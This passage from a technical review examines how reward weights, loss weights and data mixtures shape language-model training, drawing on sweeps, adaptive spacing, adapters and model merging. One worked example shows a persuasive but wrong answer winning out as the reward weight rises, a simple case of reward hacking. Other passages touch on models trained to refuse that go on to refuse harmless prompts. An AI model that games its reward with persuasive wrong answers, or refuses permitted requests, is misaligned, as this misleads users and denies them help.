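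As with counts of examples, the weights need not sum to one, so a second-order polynomial in three of them takes 30 runs instead of 18. With plain rewards, a developer can keep β fixed in all of these runs, because rescaling the weights has the same effect as changing β.

Training length also matters because rewards improve at different speeds. A surrogate fitted to results after 100 steps may reflect which reward improves first rather than the trade-off the model eventually reaches.

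The fourth difference is that the reward may not measure the quality a developer wants. For any measured outcome q, such as human-judged correctness, the theory gives

∂E_w[q]/∂w_k = Cov_w(q, r_k) / β.

The slope is negative whenever reward and quality are negatively correlated among the model's current answers. Suppose a prompt has a wrong answer with reward 0, a correct one with reward 1, and a persuasive but wrong one with reward 2. The reference model gives them with probabilities 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01. At β = 0.1, raising the reward weight from 0 to 0.225 increases the share of correct answers from 9% to 32%. Raising it further to 0.5 cuts the share to 6%, because the persuasive answer then has most of the probability. The expected reward rises at each step, from 0.11 to 1.00 to 1.94, so choosing the weight that maximizes a surrogate for the reward would mean choosing the largest one available.

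Gans proves that tuning raises the probability of exceeding any given level of quality if the reward equals true quality, but can amplify the difference if the two differ. He also points out that developers can instead leave the model unchanged, sample several answers, and use a scoring rule to choose among them. This makes the weights easy to change, because a developer can try a hundred weightings on the same stored answers, but each request takes more computation once the model is in use.

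### Sweeps over fixed weights

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) contains the best-known early sweep. The researchers trained Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, with the reward R − νC, where R is a helpfulness score from one model and C is a harm score from another. They set ν to 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100, and GPT-4 compared each trained model's answers with those of the original. Weights of 0.5 and below favoured helpfulness too strongly, and weights of 5 and above favoured harmlessness too strongly. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but still not as good as the researchers' own method, which raises the weight during training while average harm is above a chosen limit and lowers it once the model is safe enough. Dai and colleagues drew a curve to summarize the fixed-weight results, but they didn't use it to predict the outcome of an untested weight.

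Rescaled to sum to one, the seven settings put 1%, 33%, 50%, 67%, 83%, 91% and 99% of the weight on harm. Even spacing on a logarithmic scale is natural because the ratio of the weights determines the balance. In theory, a developer who has a single limit on harm to meet could use fewer runs. If expected harm can only fall as ν rises, each run rules out one side of the remaining range. Six runs in sequence would narrow the range for ν from 0.01 to 100 to one whose ends differ by a factor of 1.16, provided the noise is small enough to tell which side of the limit each run is on.

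In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems with three yes-or-no rewards, for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. They tried three fixed weightings, giving accuracy a weight of 0.5, 0.33 or 0.25 and splitting the rest equally between the other two rewards. The table shows the results in that order for three reinforcement learning algorithms. Each figure is an average over a run's Pareto-optimal checkpoints, meaning those for which no other checkpoint was at least as good on every objective and better on at least one.

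| Algorithm | Accuracy | Answer length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 83.2%, 83.2%, 83.7% | 701, 687, 650 |
| REINFORCE | 78.9%, 79.8%, 77.8% | 837, 872, 676 |
| RLOO | 82.7%, 82.0%, 83.0% | 677, 720, 565 |

Halving the weight on accuracy changed accuracy by at most 1.1 points, and accuracy rose in two of the three cases. Differences of this size are close to the seed noise in *DataFlex-RL*. Answers became 7% to 19% shorter as the weight on conciseness rose from 0.25 to 0.375. In a second set of runs with the same three weightings but different training settings, REINFORCE produced answers of 1,336 to 1,375 tokens. The training settings thus changed length far more than the weights did, and a surrogate fitted to one set of runs would have been useless for the other.

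The covariance formula may explain the flat accuracy. Lu and colleagues found that the accuracy and clarity rewards push the model in much the same direction. If the same answers earn both rewards, moving weight from one to the other hardly changes what the model should do.

The paper's main proposal is to change the weights during training. One version multiplies each weight by an exponential factor that grows with the agreement between that reward's gradient and the sum of all the gradients. The weight on conciseness soon dropped to about 0.2 because the model quickly learned to be brief, while the weight on accuracy kept growing. With GRPO, this version matched the best fixed weighting in accuracy, at 83.6%, and cut the average length from 831 tokens to 650. However, none of the fixed weightings gave conciseness less than 0.25. A run fixed at the method's final weights would show whether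 changing the weights during training helped, or whether the final weights alone explain the result.

Lu and colleagues also object that fixed weights can miss good compromises, as in the earlier example of three data weightings. These compromises lie in hollow parts of the front, the set of outcomes in which no reward can rise without another falling. The objection doesn't apply to ideal policies, because a policy that chooses at random between two others can achieve any weighted average of their expected rewards, which fills in the hollows. Real networks and unfinished training may not achieve this, so the objection can still hold in practice. Developers would then see a range of outcomes that no weight produces.

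### Spacing runs by outcome

Evenly spaced weights can waste most of a budget, as the two-answer example shows. Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, work out how quickly the outcome moves along the front as w changes from 0 to 1. For one decision and two rewards, counting the KL penalty as part of each, the speed is

√((1 − w)² + w²) × Var_w(r_1 − r_2) / β.

In the example with β = 0.05, the outcome changes almost 5,000 times as fast at w = 0.5 as at w = 0.25. Five runs spaced evenly along the front would use weights of about 0, 0.473, 0.5, 0.527 and 1.

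For such simple problems, Jiang and colleagues estimate the average rewards of the options from samples and calculate the best spacing without training anything. The error in the calculated spacing shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. For language models they learn the spacing as they go:

1. Train briefly at evenly spaced weights and measure the rewards.
2. Add up the distances between neighbouring outcomes, and fit a smooth rising curve that gives the fraction of the front covered at each weight.
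3. Read off the weights that would divide the front into equal parts, move towards them, and continue training each model from where it was.

The error in the curve has been proved to shrink steadily to a floor proportional to 1/N², where N is the number of segments. The proof requires a smooth front, two rewards that conflict, and enough training in each round.

The test used a half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that summarized Reddit posts, with one reward for quality, one for faithfulness to the post, and β = 0.05. With six evenly spaced weights, the longest gap between neighbouring outcomes was 5.9 times the shortest. With the learned spacing, it was 2.9 times, but that ratio has a standard deviation of 5.4 across evaluation batches of 64 prompts, so it is weak evidence on its own. A steadier measure, the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean, fell from 0.65 to 0.30.

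SURF fits a curve that maps a weight to a position on the front, so the curve is a kind of surrogate. Jiang and colleagues use it only to choose the next weights and don't report how well it predicts the position for a held-out weight.

### One model for every weighting

*Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (Karouzos and Aletras, 2026) introduces LambdaMix, which lets a developer measure the outcome at any weighting of two rewards after a single training run. The base model stays fixed, and each reward has its own adapter, a small set of additional parameters. During training, the weights w and 1 − w set both how strongly each adapter contributes to the model and how much each reward counts. After training, changing w changes the model immediately. Rewarded soups, discussed in the next section, also combine parameters, but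 from models trained separately.

Karouzos and Aletras tested 11 weightings on three tasks: giving helpful but harmless answers, solving mathematics problems while following format instructions, and rewriting comments to hide personal details. They used four models on each of the first two tasks and two on the third, for a total of ten sweeps. They counted a reversal whenever a reward's weight rose between neighbouring settings but its average score fell.

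| Method | Weightings per sweep | Reversals in all ten sweeps |
|---|---|---|
| LambdaMix | 11 | 10 of 200 steps |
| Separate GRPO runs | 5 | 8 of 80 steps |
| Separate GDPO runs | 5 | 9 of 80 steps |
| One model told the weights in its prompt | 11 | 77 of 200 steps |

The separate runs are the most direct evidence about ordinary training, and their results moved in the requested direction in about nine steps out of ten. Their weights changed in steps of 0.25 instead of 0.1, which should make reversals rarer. Any drop above one millionth counted as a reversal, and the rewriting task had only 111 test comments, so some reversals are probably noise. Others could be real, since the weights summed to one and training included a KL penalty. LambdaMix has few reversals partly by design, because its parameters change linearly with w.

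On the mathematics task, as the weight on accuracy rose from 0 to 1, the accuracy of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model trained with LambdaMix rose from 47.0% to 95.3%, while its compliance with the format instructions fell from 97.8% to 74.5%. Accuracy rose and compliance fell at every step, so a monotone surrogate would suit such a sweep well.

The same weights had different effects under different normalizations. With the same model and task, accuracy varied by 39 points across the five GRPO runs and by 75 points across the five GDPO runs, which standardize each reward before weighting it. A surrogate fitted to one set of runs would make large errors in predicting the other.

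LambdaMix's scores also don't reliably predict those of separately trained models. On the helpfulness task with a nine-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model and equal weights, LambdaMix scored 5.59 for helpfulness and 8.49 for harmlessness, while the separately trained GDPO model scored 5.04 and 7.75. Each gap is larger than the range of scores across the five separate GDPO models. The better scores are a reason to deploy LambdaMix itself, which needed 32,000 training answers compared with 160,000 for the five runs.

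### Predicting weights that nobody has trained

Researchers have tested predictions at held-out reward weights on small control problems. In *Predicting optimal value functions by interpolating reward functions*, Kusari and How (2019) solved a problem for several reward settings, then used a Gaussian process to predict the value of every state and action at other settings. In their Gridworld, an agent crosses a small grid to a goal and receives a penalty for each step. They solved it for penalties of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5.

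| Step penalty | Position | Typical error in predicted value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | Between solved settings | 0.010 |
| 0.23 | Between solved settings | 0.004 |
| 0.37 | Between solved settings | 0.006 |
| 0.45 | Between solved settings | 0.030 |
| 0.60 | Beyond them | 0.224 |

The interpolated values are accurate relative to the goal rewards in this problem, which are +1 and −1. At a weight only 0.1 beyond the solved range, the error was seven times the largest error inside it. In Objectworld, a grid with coloured objects that determine the reward, errors at three intermediate settings were between 0.16 and 0.28, for rewards of 0.6 to 0.8. A third test, balancing a pendulum, is less informative because Kusari and How list the test weight among those they had already solved.

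Kusari and How predicted the optimal value, which is the easiest quantity to interpolate. Each policy's value changes linearly with the weights, and the optimal value is the largest of these values, so it stays continuous even where the best policy switches. They conclude that the policy changes smoothly too, but their proof only limits how fast the value can change. In the two-answer example without a penalty, the optimal value is the larger of w and 1 − w, which doesn't jump at w = 0.5 even though the model's behaviour reverses there. A developer wants to predict that behaviour, or each expected reward separately, and both can jump.

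No published study appears to have fitted a surrogate from reward or loss weights to language-model outcomes and then tested it on held-out weights. MoDoMoDo's quadratic predicts reinforcement learning results, but from data shares rather than reward or loss weights. The sweeps by Karouzos and Aletras would allow a small first test without any new training. For each of the ten sweeps, a researcher could fit a curve to the separate runs at weights of 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1 and predict the scores at 0.5. The baseline would be the average of the two neighbouring runs, since averaging did as well as the log-linear law on the Arabic refusal data.

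## Merged models in place of training runs

Most of the surrogates described so far need training runs on a range of mixtures. With model merging, a developer can estimate outcomes for those mixtures from far fewer runs. The developer trains one model per domain or per reward, all from the same starting model, and averages their parameters with weights w. The average is itself a working model, and the developer tests it as a stand-in for a model trained on mixture w. Seven domains require seven training runs, however many mixtures the developer compares, and each additional mixture requires only an evaluation. In a pretraining study described below, one evaluation took 0.3 GPU-hours, while a short proxy run of two billion tokens took 46.

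### Why averaging can imitate training

Let g_k be the average gradient on domain k at the starting point. In plain gradient descent with learning rate η, T steps on domain k alone move the parameters by about −ηT g_k, as long as the gradient barely changes along the way. The gradient of a mixture is the weighted sum of the domain gradients, so training on the shares p_1, ..., p_m moves the parameters by

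−ηT (p_1 g_1 + ... + p_m g_m).

Averaging the separately trained models with weights p_k gives exactly the same shift.

The two results separate once the gradient starts to change. Let H_k be the curvature of the loss on domain k, a matrix that describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move. *MergeMix* derives the next term for any number of domains. With two domains and shares p and 1 − p, it simplifies to

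mixed − merged = −½ (ηT)² p(1 − p) (H_1 − H_2)(g_1 − g_2).

The error grows with the square of the training length. It is zero if the two domains have the same gradient or the same curvature, and it tends to be larger when their gradients conflict.

Suppose a model has a single parameter θ that starts at 0. The loss is 2(θ − 1)² on domain 1 and ½(θ + 1)² on domain 2, so the first loss curves four times as sharply as the second. The table compares training in very small steps on an even mixture with averaging two separately trained models.

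| Training length ηT | θ after training on the mixture | θ after averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.066 |
| 0.5 | 0.428 | 0.236 |
| Until the loss stops falling | 0.600 | 0 |

After long training, the separate models end at 1 and −1, so their average is 0, which is the starting point. The model trained on the mixture ends at 0.6 because the sharper loss has more influence on the result.

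MergeMix measures curvature on four domains and finds that a step along one domain's gradient changes the other domains' gradients less than its own, which it takes as a sign that the error is small. But even if these cross-effects were zero, part of the error would remain, because learning has diminishing returns. A model that gets half its data from a domain makes more than half the progress on that domain that it would make if all its data came from there, while averaging gives it exactly half. Merged models should therefore overstate how much performance on a domain drops when its share is cut.

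The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent, but the MergeMix experiments used a version of Adam. In the earlier example of a parameter that only code examples affect, Adam's typical step on a mixture is √p times its step on code alone, while averaging multiplies the shift by p. With 10% code, these factors are 0.32 and 0.10, so averaging could understate the effect of a small domain even in short runs.

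The merged models must share a starting model. When Belenki and colleagues averaged the parameters of models trained from scratch on separate domains, the results had a rank correlation of −0.14 with the losses from real training over 20 mixtures. Networks trained from scratch can store the same ability in different places, and averaging then destroys it. Fine-tuning meets this requirement because every run starts from the same pretrained model.

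### Choosing which datasets to include

In *Merge to Mix*, Tao, Vinken and colleagues (2025) tested merged models as substitutes for fine-tuning runs when the only choice is which datasets to include. They held out each of eight target tasks in turn and fine-tuned an image classifier on every combination of the other seven datasets. They also fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on all 63 combinations of six Japanese and English datasets and scored it on nine language tasks. To imitate training on each combination, they averaged the models fine-tuned separately on each of its datasets, with equal weights.

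The accuracies of merged and fine-tuned models had an average Pearson correlation of 0.78 on the image tasks and 0.57 on the language tasks. These averages exclude single datasets, for which the two models are identical. Two measures of similarity between the training data and the target task did much worse, with average correlations between −0.29 and 0.29.

On the image tasks, fine-tuning on the dataset combination with the best merged model averaged 52.4% accuracy, compared with 48.2% for using all the datasets and 56.8% for the best combination. Merging captured about half of the possible gain. On the language tasks, it captured almost four fifths, with an average score of 48.9, compared with 40.3 for all the datasets and 51.2 for the best combination. But on six of the nine language tasks, the selected merged model and its fine-tuned counterpart have identical scores, which suggests that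 the selection was a single dataset. If so, a developer could have made those choices without merging, by testing the six separate models.

In the image experiments, merging also clearly failed to predict the result of fine-tuning for recognizing car models. The selected merged model scored 57.8%, but fine-tuning on the same datasets gave only 42.8%, and fine-tuning on another combination reached 54.4%. On this task and three others, fine-tuning on every combination of training data made the classifier worse than it had been before, while the merged models lost much less accuracy. Tao and colleagues do not explain why. One likely cause is that merging changes the weights less. With datasets of equal size, fine-tuning on five of them together takes five times as many steps as fine-tuning on one, so to first order it adds up five weight changes, while merging averages them. A developer can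 remove this mismatch by training the mixture and each separate model for the same number of steps.

### Predicting shares in mid-training

MergeMix predicts the data shares themselves. In a first test, the researchers trained one model on mathematics and one on code, using 25 billion tokens for each. They then compared nine weighted averages of these two models with nine models trained on the corresponding mixtures. The merged and trained models' scores rose and fell together as the shares changed, but at different levels, so the researchers use merged models only to rank mixtures.

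Their main test had four domains: mathematics, code, SFT data, and web and other text. They trained four copies of an eight-billion-parameter model for five billion tokens each, at a constant learning rate, and evaluated 40 weighted averages of the copies. They fitted boosted trees to these scores to predict the scores of all other weightings. To check the predictions, they ran full training on 12 mixtures. The rank correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.92 overall, and between 0.72 (language understanding) and 0.98 (knowledge) for separate abilities. With 12 mixtures, the rough 95% intervals are 0.73 to 0.98 for the overall correlation and 0.25 to 0.92 for language understanding.

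A model trained on the chosen mixture for 200 billion tokens averaged 58.4 on the benchmarks, compared with 57.9 for a mixture engineers tuned by hand and 58.1 for a mixture from trees fitted to ten full-length runs. These gaps could be noise. The reduction in training is more convincing, because the four short runs used 20 billion tokens, while the ten trials behind the hand-tuned mixture used two trillion. The reduction is about tenfold when compared with CLIMB's published budget, which relies on a much smaller model.

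The scores of merged models changed more smoothly with the shares than those of trained models, so the researchers consider them more reliable. Smoothness is weak evidence of reliability here because all 40 averages come from the same four training runs. If the code run happened to turn out badly, every average that gives weight to code would score lower. Evaluating more averages cannot reduce that error, but a second set of four runs would reveal it.

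### Longer runs for pretraining mixtures

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report the largest check against real training in *Decouple Searching from Training*. Their method, DeMix, starts from a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 50 billion tokens of general text. They trained seven copies of this model further, each on a different dataset (one general, three mathematics and three code), with general text making up half of each copy's data. For comparison, they trained 96 reference models on random mixtures for 50 billion tokens each.

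With 30 billion tokens per copy, the merged models had a rank correlation with the reference models of 0.98 on mathematics, 0.81 on code and 0.64 on general benchmarks, or 0.81 on average. Ordinary proxy runs averaged 0.53 with two billion tokens each and needed 12 billion each to reach 0.82. Li and colleagues calculate that merging used 211 billion training tokens instead of 1,344 billion, less than a sixth, but they assume 112 proxy runs. A developer who fitted the log-linear law with three runs per parameter would need 24 runs for seven domains, or 288 billion tokens, and merging would then save about a quarter.

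The correlation was weaker among the best quarter of the reference models, where it matters most. It averaged 0.59 there, and on general benchmarks it was zero. An average of three separate correlations also doesn't show whether merged models rank compromises correctly. A smaller experiment in the paper can be used to check this. It compared merged models with models trained on the actual mixture, using one mathematics and one code dataset. The table gives both scores after 50 billion tokens and an average calculated from them.

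| Code share | Merged: mathematics, code | Merged: average | Trained: mathematics, code | Trained: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8.5, 33.2 | 20.8 | 11.8, 33.0 | 22.4 |
| 60% | 11.9, 25.5 | 18.7 | 17.4, 33.1 | 25.2 |
| 40% | 15.7, 21.0 | 18.4 | 19.7, 30.7 | 25.2 |
| 20% | 20.9, 14.3 | 17.6 | 22.1, 27.4 | 24.8 |

The merged models rank the four mixtures almost perfectly on each subject. By average score, however, the 80% code mixture ranks first among the merged models and last in real training. Cutting code from 80% to 20% lowered the code score by 19 points in the merged models but by less than six in the trained ones, as expected from diminishing returns. The 80% mixture also ranks first when merged and last in real training at 30 billion tokens, the length DeMix uses. At two billion tokens, the merged and trained models rank the four mixtures in the same order by average score.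 There is only one run per mixture, but the gaps at 50 billion tokens are large. A developer who wants to balance two abilities should therefore keep the separate runs short, or correct the merged scores with a few real runs.

DeMix's own search did fairly well despite this problem. Li and colleagues fitted boosted trees to the merged models' scores in three rounds and trained a model on the resulting mixture. With 224 merged models, its average rank against the 96 reference models was 24.0. The best mixtures from CLIMB and *RegMix* ranked 27.7 and 28.0, although those searches used twice as many training tokens. Adding more merged models didn't reliably help, since the rank worsened to 27.7 with 448. The recommended weight on the general dataset was 2% with 56 merged models, then 27%, 22%, 45% and 18% with 112, 224, 448 and 896, so the extra evaluations evidently did not settle which mixture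 was best.

### Combining predictions instead of parameters

Belenki and colleagues also train one model per domain, but they combine the models' predictions. For a mixture with shares p_i, the combined probability of the next token is

p_1 P_1 + ... + p_m P_m,

where P_i is the probability from the model trained on domain i. They store each model's probability for every token in the validation text once. Calculating the loss for a new mixture then takes only a weighted sum and a logarithm per token, without running any model again. The models don't need to share a starting point, so the method works for pretraining from scratch.

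Their theory shows that the best predictor for a mixture is a weighted combination of the best predictors for its domains, but the weights should depend on the preceding text. Suppose the code model gives the next token a probability of 0.5, all the others give it 0.01, and code makes up 10% of the mixture. With weights fixed at the domains' shares, the combined probability is 0.059 and the loss is 2.83. If the preceding text is 100 times as likely to occur in code as elsewhere, the code model should get a weight of 92%, and the loss falls to 0.78. A trained network can recognize code from its context, so combining the models with fixed weights tends to overestimate the loss.

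The results fit this explanation. On 48 held-out mixtures of seven domains, the combined predictions ranked the mixtures well by average loss, with a correlation of 0.91, but their squared error was more than twice that of predicting the same average loss for every mixture. The researchers therefore trained a regression on both the shares and the combined losses to learn the correction. They used 25 models, including the seven specialists.

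| Surrogate | Rank correlation, shares only | Rank correlation, with combined losses |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.23 | 0.98 |
| Boosted trees | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Gaussian process | 0.86 | 0.98 |

The log-linear law reached 0.92 without the extra inputs. The extra inputs therefore improve on a good formula, but by much less than they improve on linear regression. The same idea should work with merged models, whose scores could serve as inputs to a regression fitted to a few real runs. Merged models would suit fine-tuning better than combined predictions, because measuring a refusal rate requires generating answers. Generating them from combined predictions requires running every specialist at every token, while a merged model takes no more computation than an ordinary one.

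### Averages of models trained on different rewards

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) applied merging to objective weights earlier, in *Rewarded soups*. They fine-tuned one model per reward from a shared starting model, then averaged the parameters with weights that the user can choose after training. They compared the averaged models with models trained separately on weighted sums of the rewards. They hypothesize that each reward of the averaged model is at least the weighted average of the separate models' rewards, and that no model from the same training procedure can improve on one of the averaged model's rewards without lowering another. They prove that both hypotheses hold approximately for quadratic rewards with similar curvature.

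With a KL penalty, there is a more direct reason to expect good results. By the tilting formula in the previous section, the ideal policy for weights that sum to one is proportional to a product of the ideal policies for the single rewards:

π_1(y)^w_1 × ... × π_K(y)^w_K.

The log probabilities of whole answers therefore average exactly, apart from a constant. In the two-answer example with β = 0.05, the log-odds of the first answer are −20 for the model trained on one reward and 20 for the model trained on the other. A straight line between them crosses zero at w = 0.5, where the behaviour switches. So the log probabilities of two models can be used to find the switch that the measured shares of four runs missed. Averaging parameters only approximates averaging log probabilities, and only while the models stay close together.

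Averaging models gave nearly the same outcomes as training on weighted rewards. Rame and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarize text, with one reward for completeness and one for factual accuracy. They measured the area between each method's front and an ideal point, where smaller is better. On news articles, the area was 0.367 for averaged models and 0.340 for models trained on weighted rewards. On Reddit posts, the areas were 1.176 and 1.186, respectively. In an image captioning test, both were 0.140.

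Even when the fronts match, the average at w = 0.3 may not resemble the model trained at w = 0.3. It could instead match the one trained at 0.6. In the captioning test, using the user's reward weights directly as merging weights gave close to the best result for those weights, which is somewhat reassuring. In other tests the fronts themselves differed. Averaged image generators did better on both rewards than generators trained on weighted rewards, so the averages would have overestimated the results of training. A simulated walking robot did slightly better when trained on the weighted reward, so the averages would have underestimated them in that test.

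### Previews for loss weights

Better merging formulas try to reduce the second-order error. Monzón Maldonado, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Model Merging for Pareto Front Estimation in Multitask Finetuning*, treat merging as a preview that helps a developer decide which loss weights to try in real fine-tuning. They approximate the loss on each task by a bowl around that task's fine-tuned model, θ_t. Minimizing the weighted sum of the bowls gives

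θ = (w_1 H_1 + ... + w_K H_K)⁻¹ (w_1 H_1 θ_1 + ... + w_K H_K θ_K).

If every task has the same curvature, the formula gives the ordinary average. In the one-parameter example, it gives (4 × 1 + 1 × (−1)) / 5 = 0.6, which is where long training on the mixture ends. For real networks, the researchers keep only a rough estimate of curvature for each parameter. A more complex version describes each task with several bowls, obtained from several runs or checkpoints.

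For each merging method, they fine-tuned models at the five weightings that looked best in the preview. The table gives the best average accuracy on three image classification tasks and the best BLEU scores (which measure overlap with reference translations) on translation from German and French into English.

| Method | Images: best merged model | Images: best fine-tuned model | Translation: best merged model | Translation: best fine-tuned model |
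|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 79.2% | 84.1% | 25.9 | 26.7 |
| Curvature-weighted | 80.0% | 84.1% | 25.9 | 26.7 |
| Several bowls per task | 80.5% | 83.5% | 26.2 | 26.6 |
| Best over all weightings tried | – | 84.4% | – | 26.7 |

The more elaborate methods built better merged models but did not lead to better choices of weights. Even the weights chosen using ordinary averaging produced fine-tuned models within 0.3 points of the best. However, Monzón Maldonado and colleagues don't report how well five randomly chosen weightings would have done, and if most weightings give similar scores, any preview would look successful.

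The preview also showed the wrong shape for the trade-off. On the image tasks, real fine-tuning produced three clusters of models, roughly one for each task, while merged models filled the space between them. A developer who picked a balanced point from the preview might find that no weighting reaches it in training. Merging still saves a lot of time. For translation with a two-billion-parameter Gemma model, one joint fine-tuning run took 17 hours. Separate runs took eight to nine hours for each language, and a merge then took a minute, so the whole preview takes about as long as joint fine-tuning with one weighting.

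### Predicting a model and building one

A developer who plans to deploy the merged model needs it to be good, whether or not training would have given the same result. If the developer is only using merging to choose a training mixture, the merged models' scores can all be too low, as long as they rank the mixtures in the same order as the trained models' scores would.

*MAP* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) predicts the accuracy of merged models only. It adds each task's parameter shift, scaled by its own coefficient, to the starting model, evaluates a sample of merged models, and fits a quadratic to predict each task's accuracy from the coefficients. The coefficients need not sum to one, so for N tasks the quadratic has (N + 1)(N + 2)/2 parameters, or 45 for eight tasks. A quadratic is reasonable because fine-tuning changed the image classifier's parameters by only 1% to 2% of their total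 size. The fit had an R² of 0.95 with 30 evaluations for two tasks and 0.87 with 250 evaluations for eight tasks.

These figures show that a quadratic can describe merged models, but they don't measure trained ones. The paper's comparison with joint training on all the tasks shows how much merged and trained models can differ in average accuracy under randomly chosen priorities.

| Tasks | Separate model for each task | One model trained on all tasks | Merged model chosen with MAP |
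|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75.8% | 73.6% | 70.7% |
| 4 | 82.4% | 80.1% | 72.8% |
| 8 | 90.6% | 89.1% | 73.0% |

On eight tasks, a single model trained on all of them scores 1.5 points below separate models, while a merged model scores almost 18 points below. A developer who used MAP's Pareto front to predict the results of joint training would wrongly conclude that the tasks conflict badly, because most of the apparent conflict comes from merging. MAP is still useful for choosing among merged models when a developer has the eight models but not their training data.

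None of these studies measured refusal rates. Models trained only on refusals would be poor candidates for merging because, as in the Arabic study, they soon refuse most harmless prompts. A developer could instead fine-tune one model on data with no refusals and another on data with 20% refusals, then average them to preview the shares in between. To second order, the preview's error depends on the difference between the two datasets' gradients multiplied by the difference between their curvatures. Both differences are a fifth as large as they are between pure datasets, so the error is 1/25 as large at the same merging weights. In DeMix, mixing 50% general text into every copy's data raised the average rank correlation from 0.65 to 0.79, which gives this approach some support. One real run at 5% refusals would test the preview where the refusal rate is likely to change fastest.
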